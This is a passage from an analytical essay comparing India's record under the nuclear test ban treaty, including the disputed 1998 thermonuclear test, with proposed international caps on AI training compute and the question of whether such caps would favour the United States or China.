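In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led the defence research organisation's work on the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had failed. The next month he set out his case with Ashok Parthasarathi, a former adviser to Indira Gandhi, in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009). He recalled that the explosion had left the shaft undamaged and the winch frame above it standing. His organisation had reported a low yield to the government in 1998, and the atomic scientists had disagreed. At a meeting late that year the national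 security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, took a voice vote on the question among those present, including the chiefs of the armed forces, and the government then backed Chidambaram.

Santhanam was close to the events, but some of his numbers are hard to accept. He put the fission device at 25 kilotons, twice the official figure and more than Wallace's estimate for all three explosions combined. He also argued that a successful thermonuclear test would have left a crater almost 70 metres wide, but crater size depends heavily on how deep the device was buried, and he gave no depths. The intact shaft and frame are better evidence, if he remembered them correctly.

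Chidambaram's best evidence was that samples from underground contained sodium-22 and manganese-54, which he attributed to fusion. Santhanam had heard from P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that traces of both had been found in an ordinary fission reactor, so he said Chidambaram should publish the amounts. Even a clear sign of fusion would not prove that the second stage had worked, because a boosted first stage also burns some fusion fuel. Iyengar thought only part of the second stage had burned, perhaps less than a tenth.

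Nearly all the Indians in this dispute had something at stake. Chidambaram was defending his own institution's design, while Santhanam and Iyengar wanted India to test again. Wallace and Douglas had less reason to prefer one answer, and their estimates point to a failure or a very partial success. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an annual survey of nuclear arsenals, is consistent with those estimates. It credits the 1998 tests with demonstrating yields of up to 12 kilotons and finds no public evidence that India has fielded a two-stage warhead.

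Failure at this stage is common. China's second thermonuclear device also fizzled, in the country's seventh nuclear test, as did the first thermonuclear weapon attempted by the US laboratory at Livermore. China and the United States kept testing until their designs worked. India stopped testing, so a fault that an established testing state might have fixed with a year or two of work may have lasted 28 years in India.

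### India's technical objection after the tests

In its first statement, on 11 May, the Indian government said the tests would help its scientists develop "a sound computer simulation capability", which subcritical experiments could support. In the same statement, it asked for a broader treaty that would ban subcritical experiments. On 13 May, it said it had carried out that day's two explosions to improve its simulations and gain the ability to run subcritical experiments (Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998) reproduces both statements). India therefore tested partly to acquire the substitutes for testing that it had denounced for three years.

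Mistry wrote that India wanted the best of both worlds, and he expected it to stop insisting on a ban on subcritical experiments now that it could carry them out. Outlook India's *CTBT*, which listed India's 1996 objections and what had become of them, also judged that the objection to the treaty's scope had weakened. In 2016 South Asian Voices, a website on South Asian security, observed that India's arguments against the treaty now applied to India too, although some Indians still made them.

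A state can ask for a ban on testing and keep testing until the ban arrives without strictly contradicting itself. The more serious problem is with the step in India's argument that a state with few tests cannot get much out of laboratory methods. Officials now claimed that one old test and five new devices had given India a database for designing weapons of different yields and for different delivery systems. If so, a newcomer needed only a handful of explosions, not hundreds, to start using laboratory methods in place of tests, though the treaty would have forbidden even that handful.

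Chidambaram claimed only that the tests had made it possible to predict the yields of designs *related to* the ones India had exploded. The National Research Council described the same limit for every state under a test ban. If the second stage failed, India's related designs go no further than boosted fission weapons. Scientists can learn from a failure and correct their model, but they cannot be sure of the correction without another test.

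India's record therefore supports a narrower version of the claim it made in 1996. Laboratory methods became useful to India sooner than its diplomats had implied, but apparently not for the type of weapon where the five nuclear powers had the largest lead.

### From outright refusal to a moratorium

Within hours of the first tests, the Indian government said it would consider accepting some of the treaty's undertakings in return for unspecified steps by others. On 27 May 1998 it announced a voluntary moratorium on underground test explosions. Although India had said in 1996 that it would never sign the treaty, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations in September 1998 that India was ready to successfully conclude its talks with other governments, so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. He expected other states to join without conditions.

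In December 1998, Vajpayee told parliament that India was committed to turning the moratorium into a legal obligation, and that this would not constrain its nuclear deterrent (Kazi 2014, *India is a de facto member of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). Mistry thinks India was bargaining, since it mentioned disarmament less often and pressed harder for an end to sanctions and for access to restricted technology. India had already tested, so it would now give up less by accepting a ban.

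The bargain was never concluded, because the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 and India had little reason to accept an obligation that Washington had just refused. South Asian Voices reports that some in India find it diplomatically convenient that the United States and China have not ratified the treaty, because the Indian government can then avoid taking a position.

India later got much of what it wanted without signing the test ban. In July 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities, open the civil ones to international inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. The United States agreed to reverse three decades of restrictions on nuclear trade with India. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most of the world's nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule against supplying states that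 do not put all their nuclear facilities under inspection.

The BJP, then in opposition, complained that the agreement would in practice prevent India from testing. The foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, answered in October 2008 that India had the right to test and others had "the right to react". That has broadly remained India's situation. No treaty forbids it to test, but if it tested, it could lose fuel, reactors and the acceptance it gained from the exception.

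At the United Nations in October 2026, India repeated its commitment to the moratorium. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, also called for step-by-step disarmament that all states would join. The remarks reported in Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026) do not include a deadline, which had been India's central demand in 1996.

### Indian arguments for and against more tests

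Those who want India to test again cite the failed test of 1998. Santhanam argued that no country could claim a credible deterrent after two weapon tests, one of which had failed. He called it farcical to put a 25-kiloton warhead on a missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres and wanted thermonuclear warheads of 150 to 350 kilotons. The strategist Bharat Karnad argued that no country had got a thermonuclear weapon right with a single test. Both concluded that India should stay out of the treaty.

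In response, Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that India had enough data and a "comprehensive simulation capability", according to Rediff's *Pokhran II row* (2009). Later that month he said India could build fission and thermonuclear weapons of up to 200 kilotons. At the same briefing, Chidambaram said that better science and computing made it unnecessary to carry out as many tests as the United States had (The Hindu reports both statements). In 1996, Indian diplomats had cited the American tests as an advantage that no other country could match.

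Kakodkar's figure is more than four times the announced yield of the thermonuclear device. The device's designers said they had limited its yield, so it could in principle have produced more with a different second stage. But anyone who doubts that the second stage ignited has no reason to trust a calculation for a larger one.

Part of this disagreement is about strategy, which more data would not settle. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 15 kilotons, so India can threaten terrible damage with the weapons it has demonstrated. Santhanam's demand makes sense only if deterring China requires much larger explosions. Vajpayee thought it did not, and told parliament in August 1998 that India could keep its deterrent credible without further testing.

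Successive governments of both main parties have taken his side. In August 2009 the national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, said that nobody in government was debating the moratorium, and that India needed a full discussion of the test ban treaty. *India's NSA*, from the Arms Control Association, presented this as a hopeful sign, but the discussion produced no result. Kazi, writing for a government-funded institute in New Delhi, saw no need for tests unless India's security worsened significantly, and thought India could reconsider signing the treaty.

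Another argument against a new Indian test is that it would make it easier for Pakistan and China to test too. China has already conducted 45 tests and has richer laboratories, so India might correct its thermonuclear design and still end up further behind China, the rival it worries about most.

### Pakistan's linked position

Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but would not sign while India stayed out. After India tested, Pakistan did the same on 28 and 30 May 1998. Pakistan also appears to have inflated its claims. It announced a yield of 40 to 45 kilotons for the explosions of 28 May, but Wallace estimated 9 to 12.

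Pakistan has linked its position on testing to India's ever since. It declared its own moratorium, has said it will not be the first in the region to resume testing, and in 2016 offered India a bilateral agreement not to test. It also became an observer at the treaty organisation in Vienna. India has preferred to make its promise unilaterally, partly because it measures itself against China and dislikes arrangements that pair it with Pakistan.

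India was behind the five nuclear powers in 1996, but it was ahead of Pakistan, which had no confirmed test. A ban that both countries joined would have preserved that lead. India instead refused and then tested, which gained it some ground on the five but gave Pakistan the opportunity to collect its first test data within three weeks. K. Sundarji, the former army chief who had wanted India to accept even a flawed treaty, had foreseen the value of holding Pakistan back.

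Pakistan might well have signed the treaty if India had. Its stated reason for staying out was that India remained free to test, and an unprovoked Pakistani test would have brought sanctions on an economy weaker than India's.

### Why China signed

China had also conducted far fewer tests than the United States, and during the negotiations it had complained about loopholes that favoured more advanced states. Yet it signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened. China had conducted its last four tests on 15 May and 17 August 1995 and on 8 June and 29 July 1996. It announced a moratorium on the day of the last test, and the moratorium took effect the next day.

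The timing supports the simplest explanation, that China had finished the tests it needed. Western analysts generally believe that the final test series helped it complete a smaller thermonuclear warhead for mobile and submarine-launched missiles. The missiles China has deployed since then are consistent with this. One version of its mobile DF-31 entered service in 2007, and the DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads, followed in 2020.

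Refusal would also have meant breaking a recent commitment to the developing countries whose support China wanted. Unlike India, China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1992, and had accepted the promise of a test ban "no later than 1996" when the parties extended the treaty.

China could also expect to benefit in return, because the ban made it harder for the United States to develop weapons such as the X-ray laser. Such a laser might have been used in a missile defence and threatened China's small arsenal. China had helped to insist that the treaty could not take effect without India, so it also stood to gain from limits on its neighbour's testing.

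The other negotiators made one late concession to China. China feared that other states would use on-site inspections to spy on its military facilities, so it wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. Ramaker's June text had required a simple majority. Under the compromise, an inspection needs 30 votes, halfway between the 26 in Ramaker's text and the 34 China wanted. The concession seems to have removed an obstacle, but it is too small to explain why China gave up testing.

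These explanations are compatible, and China's deliberations are not public, so there is no good way to rank them. China has also never ratified the treaty. It has accepted that resuming tests would hurt it politically, but it has avoided the full legal obligation.

China and India differed mainly in what they had tested by 1996. China had exploded its first thermonuclear device 29 years earlier and had been improving the design ever since. By the National Research Council's standard, China could keep deploying modern two-stage warheads with confidence under a ban, but India could not. China met that standard with 45 tests and the United States with 1,030, so the gap in the number of tests matters much less than India's rhetoric about a thousand American explosions suggested.

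### Warhead design, numbers and missiles

The table compares the three arsenals in January 2026, using Kristensen and Korda's estimates. All the figures are approximate.

| State | Warheads | Change in a year | Yield of warheads | Longest-range missile in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | +20 | Mostly several hundred kilotons on newer long-range missiles | 13,000 km |
| India | 190 | +10 | Up to 12 kilotons demonstrated, perhaps 40 with boosting | Over 5,000 km |
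| Pakistan | 170 | None | Up to 12 kilotons demonstrated, perhaps more with boosting | 2,000 km |

The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400. China has about a sixth as many as the United States, and India has less than a third as many as China.

The test ban limits none of these numbers. A state that has a working design can build as many copies as its fissile material, factories and budget allow. Stocks of fissile material differ enormously between states. China has an estimated 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons and the United States 361, according to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a separate treaty to stop production of such material, but they have never negotiated one.

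India has made its most visible progress in missiles, which the treaty also doesn't cover. In 1998 it had no long-range nuclear missile in service. It now fields the Agni-V, which can reach most of China and may carry up to three warheads, and it may have begun sending a submarine to sea with about 12 nuclear warheads. It is also developing an intercontinental missile. All of this would have been legal even if India had signed the treaty.

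China's history also shows that an arsenal's size depends little on testing. According to Kristensen and Korda, China had the technology to put several warheads on one missile from the early 1980s but did not do so until 2014. Its recent expansion began more than two decades after its last acknowledged test. All of that expansion has taken place without new test data, unless the American accusation of a secret explosion in 2020 is correct.

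The gap in warhead design looks much as India said it would. As far as outsiders can tell, China has reliable thermonuclear warheads and India does not, 28 years after India tried to build one. Kristensen and Korda say only that India may have raised its yields since 1998 through boosting, which would be a real improvement made without a test.

A state can partly make up for a gap in warhead design with more warheads and better missiles. The area an explosion devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so one 300-kiloton warhead devastates about as much area as four 40-kiloton warheads. An Agni-V carrying three 40-kiloton warheads would devastate nearly four-fifths as much area as the 300-kiloton warhead. If the Indian warheads yield only 12 kilotons each, three of them would devastate about a third as much.

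The categories partly overlap, because testing affects how light a warhead can be. A missile can carry lighter warheads further, or carry more of them, and thermonuclear designs give far more energy for their weight. India can still improve its rockets to compensate. The frozen gap in design therefore puts India at a disadvantage, but it has not stopped India from building a force that can reach its main rivals.

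### The treaty's standing in 2026

Nine states must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect, and all but Egypt and Iran have nuclear weapons. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn their ratification.

Support for the test ban is still growing slowly elsewhere. Tonga ratified the treaty in the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told a UN meeting that there had been fewer than 12 test explosions in the past three decades. By the usual count, which treats simultaneous explosions as one test, India and Pakistan carried out two tests each in 1998, and North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017.

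States have different reasons for this restraint. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must generally avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it has said it will not join. India has not signed the test ban, so it has no such obligation and could end its moratorium with an announcement. It has still gone longer without testing since 1998 than it did between its 1974 and 1998 tests.

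Detection is good enough to make a large secret test unlikely. Douglas judged that the monitoring network, then under construction, would strongly deter secret testing in and around the Indian subcontinent. However, seismologists abroad could not find the explosions of 13 May 1998, even though India had announced them. Today's network is more sensitive, but a state could probably still hide a test of a few tons.

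### What would have happened if India had signed

We can only guess how India would have fared if it had joined the treaty in 1996, and the most plausible guesses conflict. India would have had one test to learn from, no data on boosting and no experience of testing a thermonuclear device, even unsuccessfully. It could still have deployed simple fission bombs on the same missiles. Pakistan would probably have had no test data, and there would have been no sanctions over testing. India might have got its civil nuclear agreement earlier, or might never have had the leverage to get it.

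Signing the treaty might not have prevented India's 1998 tests. It was not in force then, and it lets members withdraw when they judge that their supreme interests are at stake. The BJP had campaigned on exercising the nuclear option and could have tested anyway, though with worse diplomatic consequences.

It is just as hard to know what India would have achieved if it had kept testing. With ten more tests after 1998, it might well have a reliable thermonuclear warhead now, as China did after a similar number. It chose not to test, at first under pressure from sanctions and later because of the prospect of nuclear trade, and also because it believed the weapons it had were sufficient. India refused the ban but has behaved for 28 years almost as if it had signed. Its warhead designs still lag, as one would expect when a state that is behind stops testing. But the treaty's text did not impose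 this gap, and India's record does not show how much of it came from the international norm against testing and how much from India's own choices.

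## Proposed limits on AI training and whom they are said to favour, 2023 to 2026

No treaty limits the size of AI training runs, so there is no record to check like the thirty-year one for the test ban. The material consists of a few detailed drafts, some appeals to AI companies, and arguments from people who expect a limit to help either the United States or China. In this dispute, the United States is the leading state and China is the closest lagging one.

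### From a six-month pause to draft treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter gave no figure in FLOP. The pause was to be voluntary, though the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and the leading laboratories carried on.

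Later proposals set a numerical cap on computation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer to limit computation because regulators can measure it and step in before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests for particular dangers miss the ones nobody has thought of. But computation, measured in FLOP, is only a rough proxy for risk, and a fixed cap allows increasingly capable models as algorithms become more efficient.

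The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI models.

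A closely related draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, so that developers cannot use post-training to get around the cap. An executive council could approve larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and restrictions on buying chips. A country in India's position would therefore have a complaint about sovereignty as well as technology. Its sovereignty complaint would be stronger than in 1996, when the test ban's negotiators denied that the treaty implied sanctions.

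*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in these and other drafts. Both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. The comparison also lists a ban at 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* itself mentions 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling above which a run would face closer scrutiny.

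All four drafts depend on governments making binding rules, but the most prominent appeal of 2026 relied more on companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful systems. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among leading developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. Companies could do the first two without a treaty, and none of the three would cap training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the general call for caution.

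### Which training runs the caps would have forbidden

Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download later that year, at about 5 × 10^24. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The makers of GPT-4 and Grok 4 did not publish figures, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

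The table compares the three caps with these five runs. It also shows how quickly a developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would reach each cap if they ran at about 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Ban on runs above | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s | Runs it would have forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | All five |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 |
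| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | None of the five |

The lowest cap would still have allowed GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap is also closer to recent practice than it appears from the first row, because many of the models just behind the leaders in 2025 exceeded it only slightly.

It is hard to say whether the highest cap would already restrict any developer, because leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. But a developer with 300,000 of these chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months, so some runs in 2026 may well have passed it.

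The two drafts with the highest cap would also limit processing speed, to 10^19 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*. If these limits applied to the computers used for training, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at the lower speed and about four months at the higher. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* could therefore be much stricter in practice than its cap on total computation.

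### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, are discussing something much more modest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "superintelligence", or SI.

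On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent did not list a limit on training among these topics.

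At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's official news agency, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

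On the same day, Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for open cooperation. Trump's words seem to rule out an international training cap for now, although governments have changed position on arms control before. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

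### The charge that a limit would protect the American lead

China responded angrily to Amodei's essay. He had said that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation, but had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The foreign ministry complained more generally of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Both responses appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

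The same article quotes a more careful version of the objection from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing. This is a fair question about Amodei's combination of policies, because a slowdown could be neutral between two countries on its own but become unequal when one also controls the other's chip supply.

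Chinese criticism of the chip controls is older than the essay. An analysis from Fudan University describes how Washington moved from measures against particular firms to broader institutional arrangements. *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, in the Global Times, describes American restrictions as containment but quotes an analyst who expects them to speed up China's own research. If the analyst is right, the restrictions will do less to preserve the American lead than "containment" implies.

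In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. At a later summit in New Delhi he proposed a shared open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. His warning about unequal access is close to India's old language about nuclear haves and have-nots, though China also has a commercial interest in other countries using its systems.

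These complaints are about chip controls, a general slowdown or unequal access, not a ban on training runs above a fixed size. The charge that a training cap would protect the American lead therefore mostly extends India's 1996 reasoning to a new case.

If a cap of 10^24 FLOP had taken effect at the end of 2025, American companies would have kept the much larger models they had already trained. They could have run those models on more chips, adapted them with small amounts of post-training, or used their output to train smaller models. A company elsewhere could not have trained an equivalent from scratch. The old models would have served the same purpose as old test data in Ghose's argument. How far the American companies could advance this way depends on how much the permitted methods can achieve without larger training runs.

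### The charge that a limit would help China catch up

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the opposite case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that China favours arms control for AI because it "correctly understands that it is behind in several critical areas", especially in large general-purpose models and the hardware to run them. They write, "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

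Their other argument is that China would cheat while the United States obeyed its own laws. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. In 1999, Paul Robinson of Sandia raised the same worry about low-yield tests. The two arguments should be kept separate, because cheating could hurt the United States under any cap, while the argument about catching up would hold even if both countries complied.

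Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's motives is hard to reconcile with Beijing's response to Amodei two months later. A government that saw a slowdown as an obvious advantage might have welcomed one. But Beijing was responding to a proposal that included chip controls, and it could still favour an agreement without them. Dodge and Hochberg do not analyse a particular training cap, so their article is better evidence of American suspicion than of what a given threshold would do.

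Politicians and commentators have made cruder versions of the same charge. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accused China of "telling its citizens to build, telling ours to stop". The article was about opposition to new data centres. Blocking them would limit the supply of computing for every purpose, including running existing models.

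The most useful testimony on this side comes from Scher and colleagues, who want a cap and so have no reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. They list as one drawback of their agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but accept this because they think the alternative is a race that could end in extinction. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

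The admission is a little surprising for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, which would stop China from training large models too. It presumably refers to the lead that American companies could expect to build with bigger runs. Giving up that lead would be a real loss compared with continued racing, even if the gap stayed as it was on the day of signature. American senators had a similar worry about the test ban in 1999.

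### How the position of the cap changes who gains

Both charges can be true because they apply to different caps. If the leader's largest run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the lagging state's is DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10^24, the leader's run is 125 times as large. Suppose both sides keep the models they have already trained, and each then trains the largest new model the rules allow.

| Cap on new runs | Leader's largest run | Lagging state's largest run | Ratio |
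|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (already trained) | 4 × 10^24 (already trained) | 125 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (already trained) | 10^25 | 50 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1 |

A cap of 10^27 lets the lagging state increase its training size 250-fold, while the leader can only double its own. Dodge and Hochberg fear this outcome. A cap of 10^24 is below both states, so neither can train another model as large as the one it has, and nobody can legally reproduce the leader's existing model. A cap of 10^25 lets the lagging state gain some ground but never match the leader in training size.

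These ratios measure computation, not ability. DeepSeek-R1 was much closer to the leading models of its time than the size of its training run would suggest, and Chinese companies have probably trained larger models since. Better algorithms would also let a lagging state train more capable models each year with runs at the cap, which could eventually make the leader's old models obsolete. The example shows only the direction of each cap's initial effect.

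The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, the leading model at the time. OpenAI could not have gone beyond it, while everyone behind OpenAI could have worked to match it. This favoured the laggards about as strongly as a limit can, but only for six months. India objected to a permanent treaty, and a cap on AI training that lasted decades would give a frozen gap far more time to matter.

Chip supply matters more under a high cap than under a low one. Using counts by Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. If a tenth of China's chips worked together, and each performed like an H100, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in under three days but would need about eight and a half months to reach 10^27. American export controls would therefore do little to stop China from training up to a low cap, but could keep it from reaching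 a high one. A high cap combined with strict chip controls, the combination Lee questioned, might protect the American lead after all.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation, so that better algorithms do not make the limit useless. This would hold the permitted level of ability roughly constant, so a lagging state could reach that level but not pass it. A state that delayed using its computing allowance might also find it had shrunk, a disadvantage similar to the one India faced because of its restraint after 1974.

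A cap would affect countries further behind than China in another way. A country that had never trained a model above 10^23 FLOP could still increase its training compute tenfold under even the strictest cap, narrowing the gap with everyone else training new models. Its models would still use far less training compute than the largest ones that American and Chinese companies had kept. The test ban leaves newcomers in a similar position, because they can still build a simple bomb without testing it.

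The 10^24 cap is the proposal most like the test ban, because both let those already ahead keep the results of work that nobody may repeat. The AI drafts could still avoid this by setting a higher cap, but they are meant to prevent dangerous models, so their supporters cannot choose a number based on fairness alone.

### What scholars make of the nuclear comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that researchers regularly warn against copying nuclear institutions. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international bodies usually respond. There has also been no equivalent of Hiroshima to produce wide agreement about the danger.

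She still thinks the comparison is valuable because it can supply concepts and cautionary examples even where the technologies differ. When a method that worked for nuclear weapons looks unlikely to work for AI, the reason is informative. This defence is sensible but gives little support to predictions. Some scholars she reviews point out that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can observe what would have followed from a different choice.

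Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are more sceptical. They accept one important similarity, that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, advanced chips for AI), but they stress the differences. A government can usually tell a civilian reactor programme from a bomb programme, but the same AI system may help design a medicine or a poison. By their count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built only two.

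Two of the differences they list affect whether a cap would freeze a gap, but in opposite ways. Anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it, and in 2024 many models one generation behind the best were free to download. Data from nuclear tests have never circulated like that. If developers kept releasing strong models under a cap, a lagging state could obtain much of what it was forbidden to train. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. American agencies described this in September 2026 as malicious extraction, while China's commerce ministry said that many AI companies do it.

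The other difference, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that the advantages of AI do not level off as those of nuclear weapons do. India could fall behind China in warhead design and still believe it had enough to deter an attack. A country with second-rate AI might never have enough, because its companies and armed forces would constantly be competing with better systems. If so, a frozen gap would hurt the country behind more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero assert this difference in a summary chart without arguing for it in detail, and it may apply to economic competition more than to some military uses.

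Some of the scholars Hatz reviews also consider whether nuclear-style controls are fair. Boudreaux and colleagues looked at the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it because it appeared to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism also made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest combining limits on the spread of advanced AI with arrangements to share its benefits.

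Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because by 1968 the two superpowers could destroy each other and had a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability requires. On this reasoning, a training cap becomes easier to negotiate as China catches up with the United States in AI. Countries further behind might see an agreement reached on those terms much as India saw the test ban.

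## What AI developers can improve without larger training runs

Under a training cap, developers could still improve AI, mainly through better algorithms, post-training, more inference compute, tools built around a model, and AI systems that do research. Whether the cap would freeze a gap depends on how much these methods can achieve and whether they need something only the leader has. Some start from models the leader has already trained, much as stockpile stewardship starts from old test data, while others work for any competent team with a few chips.

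### Better algorithms from small experiments

Researchers usually test a change to an algorithm by training small models with and without it, and they use it in a large run only if it keeps working as the models grow. A cap on large runs doesn't stop these small experiments, so how much developers can still improve their algorithms depends heavily on how much computation the useful experiments need.

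*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in unusual detail. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Limiting the list to methods the developers had used excluded ideas that were often cited but rarely adopted.

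For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017 on one machine with eight chips. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several words ahead instead of one, took nearly 10,000 times as much in 2024. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

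He then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips per developer. These limits are very tight, since GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could supply in about a week. Most of the methods that the eight-chip limit excludes spread training over large clusters, and developers would have less use for those under a cap.

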